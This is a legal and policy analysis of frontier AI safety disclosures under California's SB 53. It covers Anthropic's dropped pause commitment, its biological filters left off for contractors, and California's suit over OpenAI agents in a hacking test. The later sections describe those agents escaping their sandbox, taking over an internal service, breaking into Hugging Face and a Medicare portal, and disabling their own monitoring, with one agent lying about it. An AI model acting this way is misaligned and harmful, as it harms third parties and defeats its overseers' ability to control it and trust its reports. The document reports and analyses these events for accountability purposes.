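A developer can also end such a dispute by changing its framework. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly dropped the central commitment of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

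This is a serious argument for letting companies drop commitments. A company that will lose a lot of money if it reports a dangerous capability has a strong reason not to find one. If it drops the commitment and then assesses its models honestly, a regulator may learn more about them. But companies will feel this pressure as long as finding a dangerous capability loses them money, and removing that consequence also removes much of the protection.

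SB 53 may not have required Anthropic to announce the change. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the scaling policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. If only the compliance framework counts as Anthropic's framework under the Act, the duty to publish and justify material changes does not cover the pause commitment. Anthropic would still have to avoid misleading statements about the scaling policy, because the policy is part of how it manages catastrophic risk.

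Anthropic later also reworded one of its weapons thresholds. A rewording can matter as much as a deletion and is harder to notice. Suppose a developer requires extra security for any model that "could" help a novice build a biological weapon, then changes "could" to "would probably". A model with a 30% chance of providing enough help would need the extra security only under the old wording. The developer would have weakened a safeguard without changing any software. It should at least tell readers which of its models, if any, the new wording affects.

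Publishing a change keeps the framework itself from misleading readers of the new version, but it does not help people who relied on the old one, such as a customer who signed a two-year contract because of the pause commitment. Older system cards and sales pages may also still describe that commitment.

SB 53's requirement that developers justify a change does not give the public much protection. The law sets no standard for an adequate justification, so "our competitors do not do this" might be enough. The developer can make the change first and publish it up to 30 days later, and no official can reverse it. By contrast, a nuclear operator must get approval before making a change that has more than a minimal effect on safety.

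### Does the ban reward silence?

Critics of SB 53 have worried that its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk will make companies and their employees say less about the subject, since a developer that never discusses it cannot mislead anyone about it. They expect this especially in interviews and blog posts, where the law does not require companies to say anything. For example, a company's lawyers might prefer that a researcher not publish a candid estimate of some danger.

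The Act limits this problem in two ways. Large developers cannot stay completely silent, because they must publish a framework and summarise their risk assessments. The good-faith exception should also protect a researcher whose honest and reasonable estimate turns out to be wrong. The Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million and allows no private lawsuits under it, so a large company has little to fear from an occasional mistake, although a securities claim over the same statement could cost it far more.

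The Act does more to encourage vagueness. "We use several layers of protection" is hard to prove false, but "our filter checks every response for every user" becomes false as soon as one user or response is exempted. In August 2025 xAI published an exact limit, promising not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, but anyone could see the discrepancy. If xAI had promised only to deploy "suitably honest" models, readers would have had no limit to compare the score with.

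Itemised disclosure is a better answer to this than repealing the ban, because a developer that must list every exemption gains nothing by being vague elsewhere. Repeal would not solve the problem, since companies could then publish detailed but false descriptions.

### Amendments and federal preemption

In 2026, New York repealed the original text of its RAISE Act, passed the year before, and replaced it with a version that follows California's law much more closely.

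Congress could preempt all the state laws, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. On March 20, 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws. According to Gallagher, the recommendations did not include federal requirements for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026, and a recommendation alone does not displace a state statute.

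OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules that include common testing and independent assessment. Such a federal law could give regulators more information than state laws do now. If Congress instead followed the March recommendations, a developer could break its published framework without violating any frontier AI law in the United States, although a false statement about the framework could still lead to a fraud or consumer protection case.

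## Anthropic's biological-weapons filters: eleven months switched off for contractors

From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors could use Anthropic's models without the filters meant to stop those models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic had not noticed. In February 2026, with the filters still off, it published a safety report that listed them among its protections.

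The facts are undisputed because Anthropic disclosed them itself in its second *Risk Report*, on August 14, 2026. It is harder to determine whether the February report breached any duty and how soon Anthropic had to correct it.

### One setting turned off two safeguards

These filters, which Anthropic calls blocking classifiers, are separate AI models that check conversations in real time and stop responses that could help with a weapon. To build one, Anthropic writes a "constitution" describing which biology content is harmful and which is allowed, then trains the classifier on examples based on it. The filters also block some legitimate science, so in 2026 Anthropic narrowed the one on its public model Fable 5. Anthropic announced this change, which also weakened a safeguard.

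The contractors worked on human-feedback platforms, where people talk to a model or rate its answers to help the developer improve it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, traffic from these platforms carried a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both blocking and logging, so traffic that should have raised an alarm "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

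The problem was hard to see because blocking and logging were both off. If only the blocking had failed, the logs would have contained many dangerous requests that had gone through. Without logs, it looked as if no contractor ever asked about dangerous pathogens. Anthropic had first released models with these filters in May 2025, so the filters had never run on the platforms, and there was no sudden drop in blocked requests to notice. A rule like the nuclear regulator's 10 CFR 50.59, which requires operators to evaluate changes to a plant, might not have helped either, because the platforms had been this way from the start.

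The contractors generated about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,660 each. The vast majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even" people in CB-1, Anthropic's category for individuals or small groups with limited resources who want to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. According to a footnote, before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor as a red-teamer, someone who deliberately tries to get harmful answers out of a model.

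### The search for misuse

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message that people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure, 378 came from red-teaming, and the remaining 62 came from other sources.

Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve either legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The company thinks meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks, according to the security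 blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

That reasoning is weaker than it sounds, because a contractor with thousands of exchanges could have spread one project over many short conversations. It would be more convincing if Anthropic had also reviewed each person's conversations together.

The sampling is a bigger weakness. By Anthropic's account, a red-teaming job was a likely way for someone with bad intentions to get access, and a real attempt by a red-teamer would look much like the work they were paid to do. Staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If one of the 378 had been a genuine attempt, a random sample of that size would have had a 92% chance of missing it.

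Still, very few people want to build such a weapon, and the likeliest reason Anthropic found no serious misuse is that there was none.

### Contractors with an unauthorised key

In April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic to a second problem on the same platforms. A handful of people working for data-labelling vendors had obtained, through a security flaw, an API key, which is a credential that lets software send requests directly to a model. They used it to access models that were not part of their job.

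The access path stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody obtained the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or any customer data.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that anyone had used the key for biological weapons. He worried more about distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on the outputs of a better one.

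The incident involved far fewer people than the filter gap, but it is relevant to how much Anthropic could rely on its contractors. At least a few were willing to break the rules to get access to a better model, and Anthropic learned of it from an outsider.

Unlike the filter gap, this incident involved unauthorised access, so the SEC's rule on cyber incidents could have applied if Anthropic had been a listed company and the incident was material.

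### The rating that Anthropic revised

Anthropic's first *Risk Report*, from February, rated four kinds of catastrophic risk. For "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, meaning known types, the rating was "very low but not negligible". The report based this partly on ASL-3, Anthropic's stricter set of protections, which it applied to its more capable models. On the human-feedback platforms, several of those protections were missing or beside the point:

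| Protection described in February | On the human-feedback platforms |
|---|---|
| Real-time filters | Off |
| Offline monitoring | Received no flagged traffic from the filters |
| Manual vetting of users exempt from the filters | Left to vendors, many of which could not have stopped even a poorly resourced attacker |
| Finding and fixing jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) | Beside the point, because nobody needed a trick to get past a filter that was off |

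According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that the February one "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It therefore raised its assessment of the non-novel risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

In August, Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that models act against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". This new assessment followed incidents in cybersecurity tests and was not a correction of the February report. The rating for *novel* biological weapons was already "low" in February, with substantial uncertainty.

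Mowshowitz pointed out that these labels have no strict definition, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic thought the risk had changed. "Very low" might mean one chance in a million and "low" one in 100,000, or the two might be much closer together.

### Was the gap material?

Anthropic did not know about the gap in February. That affects whether it was to blame, but not whether the gap was material. At North Anna, the geological fault was material even though VEPCO's managers did not know what the geologist had told their engineer.

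By the North Anna standard, the gap was clearly material. An expert assessing the risk of biological weapons would want to know that 50,000 poorly vetted people could use the models without filters, especially after reading that Anthropic manually vetted anyone with an exemption. Anthropic changed its own rating once it learned of the gap, which is good evidence that the gap was material. The change also suggests the omission was more serious, because the nuclear regulator treats an omission that way if the missing information would probably have changed the regulator's position.

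Anthropic could reply that the revised rating was still "low" and that it found no clear misuse. The second point may partly persuade an investor, who mostly cares whether something expensive happened, but a safety regulator would also care about what could have happened. As with VEPCO's inactive fault, someone had to investigate the gap before anyone could know that it had probably done no harm.

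The size of the possible harm matters too. Mowshowitz quotes the August report's estimate that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damages. By the same arithmetic, an extra one-in-a-million chance would imply tens of millions. A gap that was "very unlikely" to raise the risk could therefore still be material under *Basic*, which weighs the probability of an event together with its magnitude.

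The discovery also raised doubts about Anthropic's other safeguards. The company wrote that it now thought it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". If one flag could disable a major filter and its logs for eleven months, a regulator should be less confident in every other safeguard that nobody has recently tested. That would be true even if all 133 million exchanges had been harmless.

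### When the duty to correct arises

In securities cases, US courts generally recognise a duty to correct a statement of fact when a company learns that it was wrong from the start, even if the company believed it at the time. They are more divided over a duty to update a statement that was accurate at first but later became misleading, as Boeing's early description of MCAS did when the company expanded the system. Anthropic's February report was wrong on the day it came out, so it fits the better-established duty. But that duty protects investors, and Anthropic did not sell shares to the public until November.

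The gap probably did not count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, because it caused no known harm and no model had deceived anyone. The Act does not expressly require developers to correct earlier statements, so the attorney general would have to argue that Anthropic repeated its February claims by leaving them online.

In a passage dated February 22, 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the company's safety goals, said that its most powerful models "are safeguarded with ASL-3 protections". Anthropic updated other parts of the page on May 5, after the filters had come back on, but left that sentence unchanged. The sentence may well have been true by then, but its date implies that it describes February, when it was badly incomplete. Anthropic was already editing the page, so adding a short note would have taken almost no effort.

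The duty should start when the company knows the statement was materially wrong, even if it hasn't finished measuring the consequences. Anthropic presumably knew by the end of April, when the filters were running on the platforms. It published the correction at least 15 weeks later, whereas a nuclear operator would have had two working days to notify its regulator.

Anthropic had some good reasons to wait. Announcing an open gap would have invited people to use it, though this concern largely disappeared once the filters were on. Anthropic also had an enormous number of messages to search, which justifies delaying the full account but not a brief notice that the February rating was under review. SolarWinds announced its hack within days of learning the cause.

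A strict duty could also discourage companies from looking for their own mistakes. Anthropic said it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps, and The Next Web noted that no rival had published a comparable disclosure about its own safeguards. A regulator who punished only the errors that companies report would make Anthropic look worse than a competitor that had never checked for errors. The nuclear regulator's usual leniency towards errors that a company promptly finds and corrects would work better, provided that "promptly" means in less than 15 weeks.

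### Would good faith excuse the February report?

SB 53's ban on misleading statements was already in force in February, so Anthropic would have to rely on the Act's good-faith exception, which applies only if the statement was also reasonable.

Nothing suggests that the people who wrote the report knew about the flag. It is less clear whether the report was reasonable. In Anthropic's favour, the logs also failed, which hid the filters' failure, and the flag was a small setting in a very large system. Against it, Anthropic knew that huge numbers of contractors were talking to its models, yet it left the platforms they used out of its assessment. Someone could have found the gap in minutes by using an ordinary contractor account to send a request that the filter should block. The nuclear licensing board that fined VEPCO wanted to deter this kind of ignorance.

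A court would probably still excuse the report, because the Act does not specify what checks a developer must make. It would be much less likely to excuse a second report that made the same claim without such a test, and this excuse would not apply to anyone who repeated the claim after learning about the gap.

### Who checks a safety report for omissions

In August Anthropic gave an instance of its own model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Anthropic published the review in the report's section on misalignment, so it doesn't show that the account of the biological filters is accurate or complete.

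The model noted its conflict of interest and called the section candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. One passage was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also entirely redacted an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment. The model argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version of the incident, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

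Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. Publishing them was a real concession, because readers now know that the incident exists. But readers can't judge whether the incident was material, and the only published opinion on that comes from a model made by Anthropic, which redacted the incident.

A similar review in February might well have missed the filter gap. Reviewers usually compare a draft with internal records, and there was no record of the flagged traffic. A reviewer with access to the code could have found the flag, but probably only by looking for it.

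There are good reasons for some redactions. Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring to keep them out of search results and training data, where future models could learn them. Other redactions leave readers with very little information. The August report lists ten controls against the theft of model weights and redacts caveats on six, without identifying which six.

Outside reviewers can help if they see what Anthropic has removed. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, the text it had redacted and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. In May 2026, METR published a review of the February report's section on automated research, concluding that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating. That review did not cover the section on biological weapons, so METR had no particular reason to ask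 about contractors.

The terms of such reviews have varied. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report for METR using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. A reviewer working this way can find a bad argument or a fact that the company cut from the public version, but has little chance of finding a fact that the company never wrote down.

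Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced a more ambitious arrangement in which a METR team would get "employee-like access" and publish the results of its own risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

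The first results came on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they still have to trust METR.

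The access did lead to a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Three days earlier, Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

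Both November assessments concerned automated research, not biological weapons. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that Anthropic also named as an evaluator, would be a natural choice to examine the filters. Reading the safety report more closely would not have revealed the gap, but an evaluator with access like METR's could send forbidden requests from every type of account, including contractors' accounts, and see which ones the filters block.

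## California v. OpenAI: safeguards removed during testing

Unlike Anthropic, which left its filters off for contractors by mistake, OpenAI deliberately removed protections from some of its models to measure how well the models could hack without them. In July 2026, agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) running on those models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

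California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect people. The case is at an early stage, and his claims are allegations except where OpenAI has confirmed the facts.

### How the agents got out

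OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident in August. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, and the research model did most of the damage. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet.

No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some may have been impossible. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They took over an internal service that supplied software packages and used it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed in these messages. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

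The complaint alleges that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, over roughly two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models or data.

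The report's timeline shows that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, one internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the service | On-call staff traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that it did not have to stop |
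| July 4–5 | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Staff found the takeover, shut the service down and rebuilt it with some flaws blocked |
| July 7–8 | Reached the internet again | Restarted the hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Broke into parts of Hugging Face | Had not yet noticed |
| July 16–17 | | Saw Hugging Face announce a break-in, and asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
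| July 19–20 | Attacked OpenAI's internal systems | Investigated an alert, connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlighted OpenAI's finding that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack.

The monitoring tool worked on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and the people who answered the alert correctly identified its source but let the test continue. After the July 5 alert, the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise how significant the messages between agents were. OpenAI's staff investigated and still missed the danger, unlike Uber's test operator, who failed as a human backstop because she was not watching the road. Even an accurate promise in a safety report that staff respond to every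 alert would not have shown a regulator whether they would stop a test.

If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity that set it off.

OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to review the incident. But it limited their review to events between July 7 and 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review therefore did not cover the decisions of June 27 and July 5, which are among the most relevant to the state's claim that OpenAI missed warnings.

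### The missing protections

The models ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in OpenAI's products. They also ran without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, and without the products' standing instructions to stay within bounds. OpenAI monitored some models' written reasoning, but it had focused this monitoring on the coding agents its staff used, not on research tests like this one.

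There was a good reason to remove the filters. If a filter blocks every hacking attempt during testing, a model that is very good at hacking will look harmless, and the developer may release it with too little protection. A regulator deciding how dangerous a model is would want the test results without the filter.

That reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff, because such a monitor does not change the score. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The standing instructions are a less clear case because they might make a model more cautious in the hacking task itself, but OpenAI could have told the agents to attack only the assigned target.

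In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software from its coding product, Codex. With these protections, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. This result is strong evidence that the missing protections mattered, but it has little bearing on blame because OpenAI did not have it in July.

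### The assurances and the facts

The state's main claim of deception is that OpenAI assured the public that its tests took place "under strict control and with constant oversight". Those words come from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and they are the state's description, not a quotation from OpenAI. The introduction to the complaint summarises the company's other assurances too:

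| Assurance, as the state describes it | What the state alleges | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Strict control over tests | OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections. | It disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' real abilities. |
| Constant oversight | OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. | Staff investigated alerts in June and July. Some early signals could have led to a quicker response. |
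| Robust monitoring | OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. | Its own alert on July 19 began the investigation that uncovered the connection. |
| Sandboxes strong enough to prevent a break-out | Agents got out and attacked another company. | The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and the limits on internet access "proved insufficient". |
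| Appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. | It resumed testing on July 7 after blocking the flaws it had identified. |

The two sides' accounts of the discovery differ less than they seem to. Hugging Face knew of the attack first and announced it on July 16. OpenAI says it then found the connection itself when it came across Hugging Face passwords and keys in files its agents had stored, and that Hugging Face confirmed the match. In both accounts, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until about nine days after the break-in began, which is hard to reconcile with constant oversight.

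The state may be understating what OpenAI knew. By July 5, OpenAI staff had discovered that agents had taken over one of the company's own systems. That was a loss of control whether or not anyone knew about Hugging Face.

To prove deception, the state will need OpenAI's exact words and their dates. Suppose OpenAI had written in January that it tested models "in isolated environments". As far as anyone knew then, that would have accurately described the design. If OpenAI had repeated the sentence on July 6, several employees would have known that agents had already escaped from one of those environments. Even if the writer had not known, the North Anna licensing board's approach would not excuse the statement.

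According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to put in place the continuous, robust monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework calls for. "Continuous monitoring" is a factual claim that the state can check against records, while "appropriate safeguards" is vague enough that OpenAI could defend it. The monitoring claim is therefore potentially a stronger point for the state than the general assurances, much as the SEC had more success with SolarWinds' specific claims about passwords than with its broad risk warning. OpenAI could reply that a company can set a goal in a framework without claiming to have reached it.

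### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

The number alone does not show that the public list was misleading. Readers would have expected more incidents if OpenAI presented the 27 as examples. But the list would be a half-truth if OpenAI presented them as all the serious cases and at least one of the missing incidents was serious.

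It is unclear how serious the incidents were. Bonta described them as "involving loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites", according to CNBC's report, quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). That description might cover both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that stole passwords. A reasonable regulator would want to know how many of each there were before deciding how worried to be.

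OpenAI could face trouble here for calling the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events" in its August report. That may fairly describe how this attack came about, but a reader could easily conclude that agents hardly ever escaped. If OpenAI already knew of dozens of other cases, it should have mentioned them beside that description. If it found most of them later by searching old records, the description was merely premature, though OpenAI would still have had reason to correct it.

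Bonta's office served a subpoena on September 30. The state alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

If that is true, OpenAI may have broken its duty to answer, but an open refusal does not mislead an investigator the way Cruise's crash report did. The investigator knows details are missing and can ask a judge to order their release. It would have been much worse if OpenAI had provided an incomplete list and described it as complete.

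### The legal route

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It does not cite SB 53, although that law, including its ban on misleading statements, was in force throughout the incident.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Fraudulent" has a broader meaning here than in securities law. The state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive members of the public, but it does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on them. A practice can be "unfair" if its harm outweighs its benefits, although California courts have used several definitions. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks another law, so the state could use SB 53 by arguing, for example, that OpenAI failed to follow its published framework.

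The state has reasons to prefer the older law. That law has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception when the claim is that a practice was likely to deceive. SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company fell far short of that. But OpenAI might object that the state is using a general law to avoid an exception that the Legislature deliberately wrote for AI developers.

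The maximum penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The state has named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000. If it counted one violation by each defendant for every one of a million Californians who read a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $5 billion. Judges can set a lower amount per violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Those penalties were imposed under this law and a related one on advertising, and were based on a count of individual communications.

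The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI told anyone. A public nuisance substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right shared by a community or a large number of people. Traditional examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. The state argues that almost any product or service that relies on a computer system or an internet connection could be at risk the next time OpenAI loses control of its agents.

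This claim fits the harm better because Hugging Face was harmed by the attack, not by believing an assurance. But the state will have to show that the danger extends well beyond the companies already attacked and that OpenAI's conduct is unreasonable. OpenAI can point out that it has shut down the research model and stopped the hacking test. The state can answer that other incidents involved different tests and that OpenAI plans to keep building more capable models.

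Besides penalties, the state wants the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to end the alleged nuisance and unlawful practices. Such an order would last longer than OpenAI's own pause in training its most capable models, which the company announced on September 25 and ended on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire's account of the complaint.

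The Federal Trade Commission could examine the same assurances under its own deception test.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Florida, for example, alleges that the company falsely assured users that its product was safe (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI CEO*).

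### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the incident the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity" by publishing detailed technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards, and creating a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He added that OpenAI took misalignment seriously and would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general's office to share information and advance practical safety standards for the whole industry.

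The point about other labs has some force, because a court may hesitate to call a practice unreasonable when one company does it if many others do it too. Anthropic told investors that four of its models had got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Johnson noted testimony to Congress from METR and similar organisations that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

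Comparing OpenAI's testing with its competitors' is a weaker answer to the claim of deception. If OpenAI described its tests as tightly controlled when they were not, the description misled readers even if competitors ran their tests just as loosely. The comparison could even help the state, because a reader who believed the assurances would have thought OpenAI was more careful than its rivals.

OpenAI's transparency since July counts in its favour. In its August report, OpenAI was unusually frank about the alerts its staff dismissed, and the state could base much of its case on that report. But these later disclosures do not prove that OpenAI's earlier statements were accurate, and the state's complaint about the subpoena concerns information that OpenAI has not published.

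### Are safeguards in internal testing material?

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its released model blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, then tests the same model internally without that block. The statement is still true and does not mislead customers about the product. Similarly, a carmaker that advertises automatic braking has made no claim about a prototype it drives with modified brakes. If the statement is read as covering only the released model, the failure to disclose the missing safeguard is a pure omission.

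The answer changes if the developer's statement covers more than the released product. "Our models block requests for help with cyberattacks" includes models under test, at least on its natural reading. A promise of safeguards "throughout development" does too, and the state says OpenAI promised something close to that. OpenAI would then have to argue that readers understood an exception it had not mentioned.

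An expert reader might have assumed that OpenAI tested the model's hacking ability without its filters, since that is a sensible and familiar practice. Disclosing the absence of filters would add little to that reader's total mix of information. But the same expert might not have guessed that nobody was systematically reading the agents' reasoning, that the sandbox depended on a service the agents could take over, or that the agents had already taken it over once. Those facts bear on whether the sandbox could replace the missing filters.

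How much the omission matters also depends on who is deciding. A person choosing a chatbot mostly wants to know how it will behave when they use it, and OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Many would have subscribed anyway. This makes the state's case harder, because the fraud part of the Unfair Competition Law is about deceiving the public, and courts usually ask what a reasonable consumer would think important. A business that keeps its code on Hugging Face might care much more, but as a potential victim rather than as OpenAI's customer.

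A regulator responsible for public safety has little reason to care whether a dangerous model is part of a product. An unreleased model with its filters off can do more damage than a released one with its filters on, as the research model showed. SB 53 reflects this by covering internal use as well as released models. An official reading a developer's summary of risks from internal use would need to know which safeguards were off and what had replaced them.

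There are reasonable objections to reporting every experiment. Developers run a huge number, each with slightly different settings, and reporting them all would bury officials in detail. It could also show attackers where a company is weak, and might discourage the tests that reveal how dangerous a model is. But most of the relevant facts in the OpenAI case concerned the shared test environment, not individual experiments, so OpenAI could have described that environment once and updated the description after agents took over the package service.

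### The late notice to Australia

A failed test can affect people who have never read the developer's safety reports. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". California appears to mean this breach when it alleges that OpenAI's agents accessed foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

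Like the North Anna fault, the breach would have been material from the first day, even if it turned out to do almost no harm. Australian officials could have closed the gap, checked what the agent had seen and decided whether to warn patients.

Whether the delay was OpenAI's fault depends on when its staff learned of the breach. If they discovered it in September while searching old records, they reported it promptly. If someone knew in June or July, the delay is very hard to justify, especially since in the Hugging Face case OpenAI told the company the same day it made the connection.

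SB 53 would not have filled this gap, because it requires developers to report certain incidents to the state but not to the owner of a system that a model broke into. The owner has to rely on other laws or the developer's goodwill, or notice the break-in on its own, as Hugging Face did.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI's plan to prevent another escape relies heavily on monitoring. In August it announced that it aimed to monitor the reasoning of every model connected to tools. In October it disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Boone reported that Bonta cites this in the lawsuit. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. One of the agents then falsely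 denied it. OpenAI thought this might be a "benign" excess of persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

This disclosure is material because it changes how much a regulator can rely on the August plan. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions while running, and agents disable it before 10% of those actions. The monitor would then catch only 85.5% of dangerous actions, and the share it misses would rise from 5% to 14.5%. A developer that kept reporting the 95% figure would be accurately describing the monitor's performance while running, but omitting that agents sometimes turn it off.

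OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the two cases, which outsiders could hardly have discovered. The cases may also have triggered SB 53's duty to report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, since the agent's false denial comes close to that description. OpenAI could argue that the agent lied only after weakening the monitor, or that a misunderstood instruction does not show the increased risk of catastrophe that the law requires.

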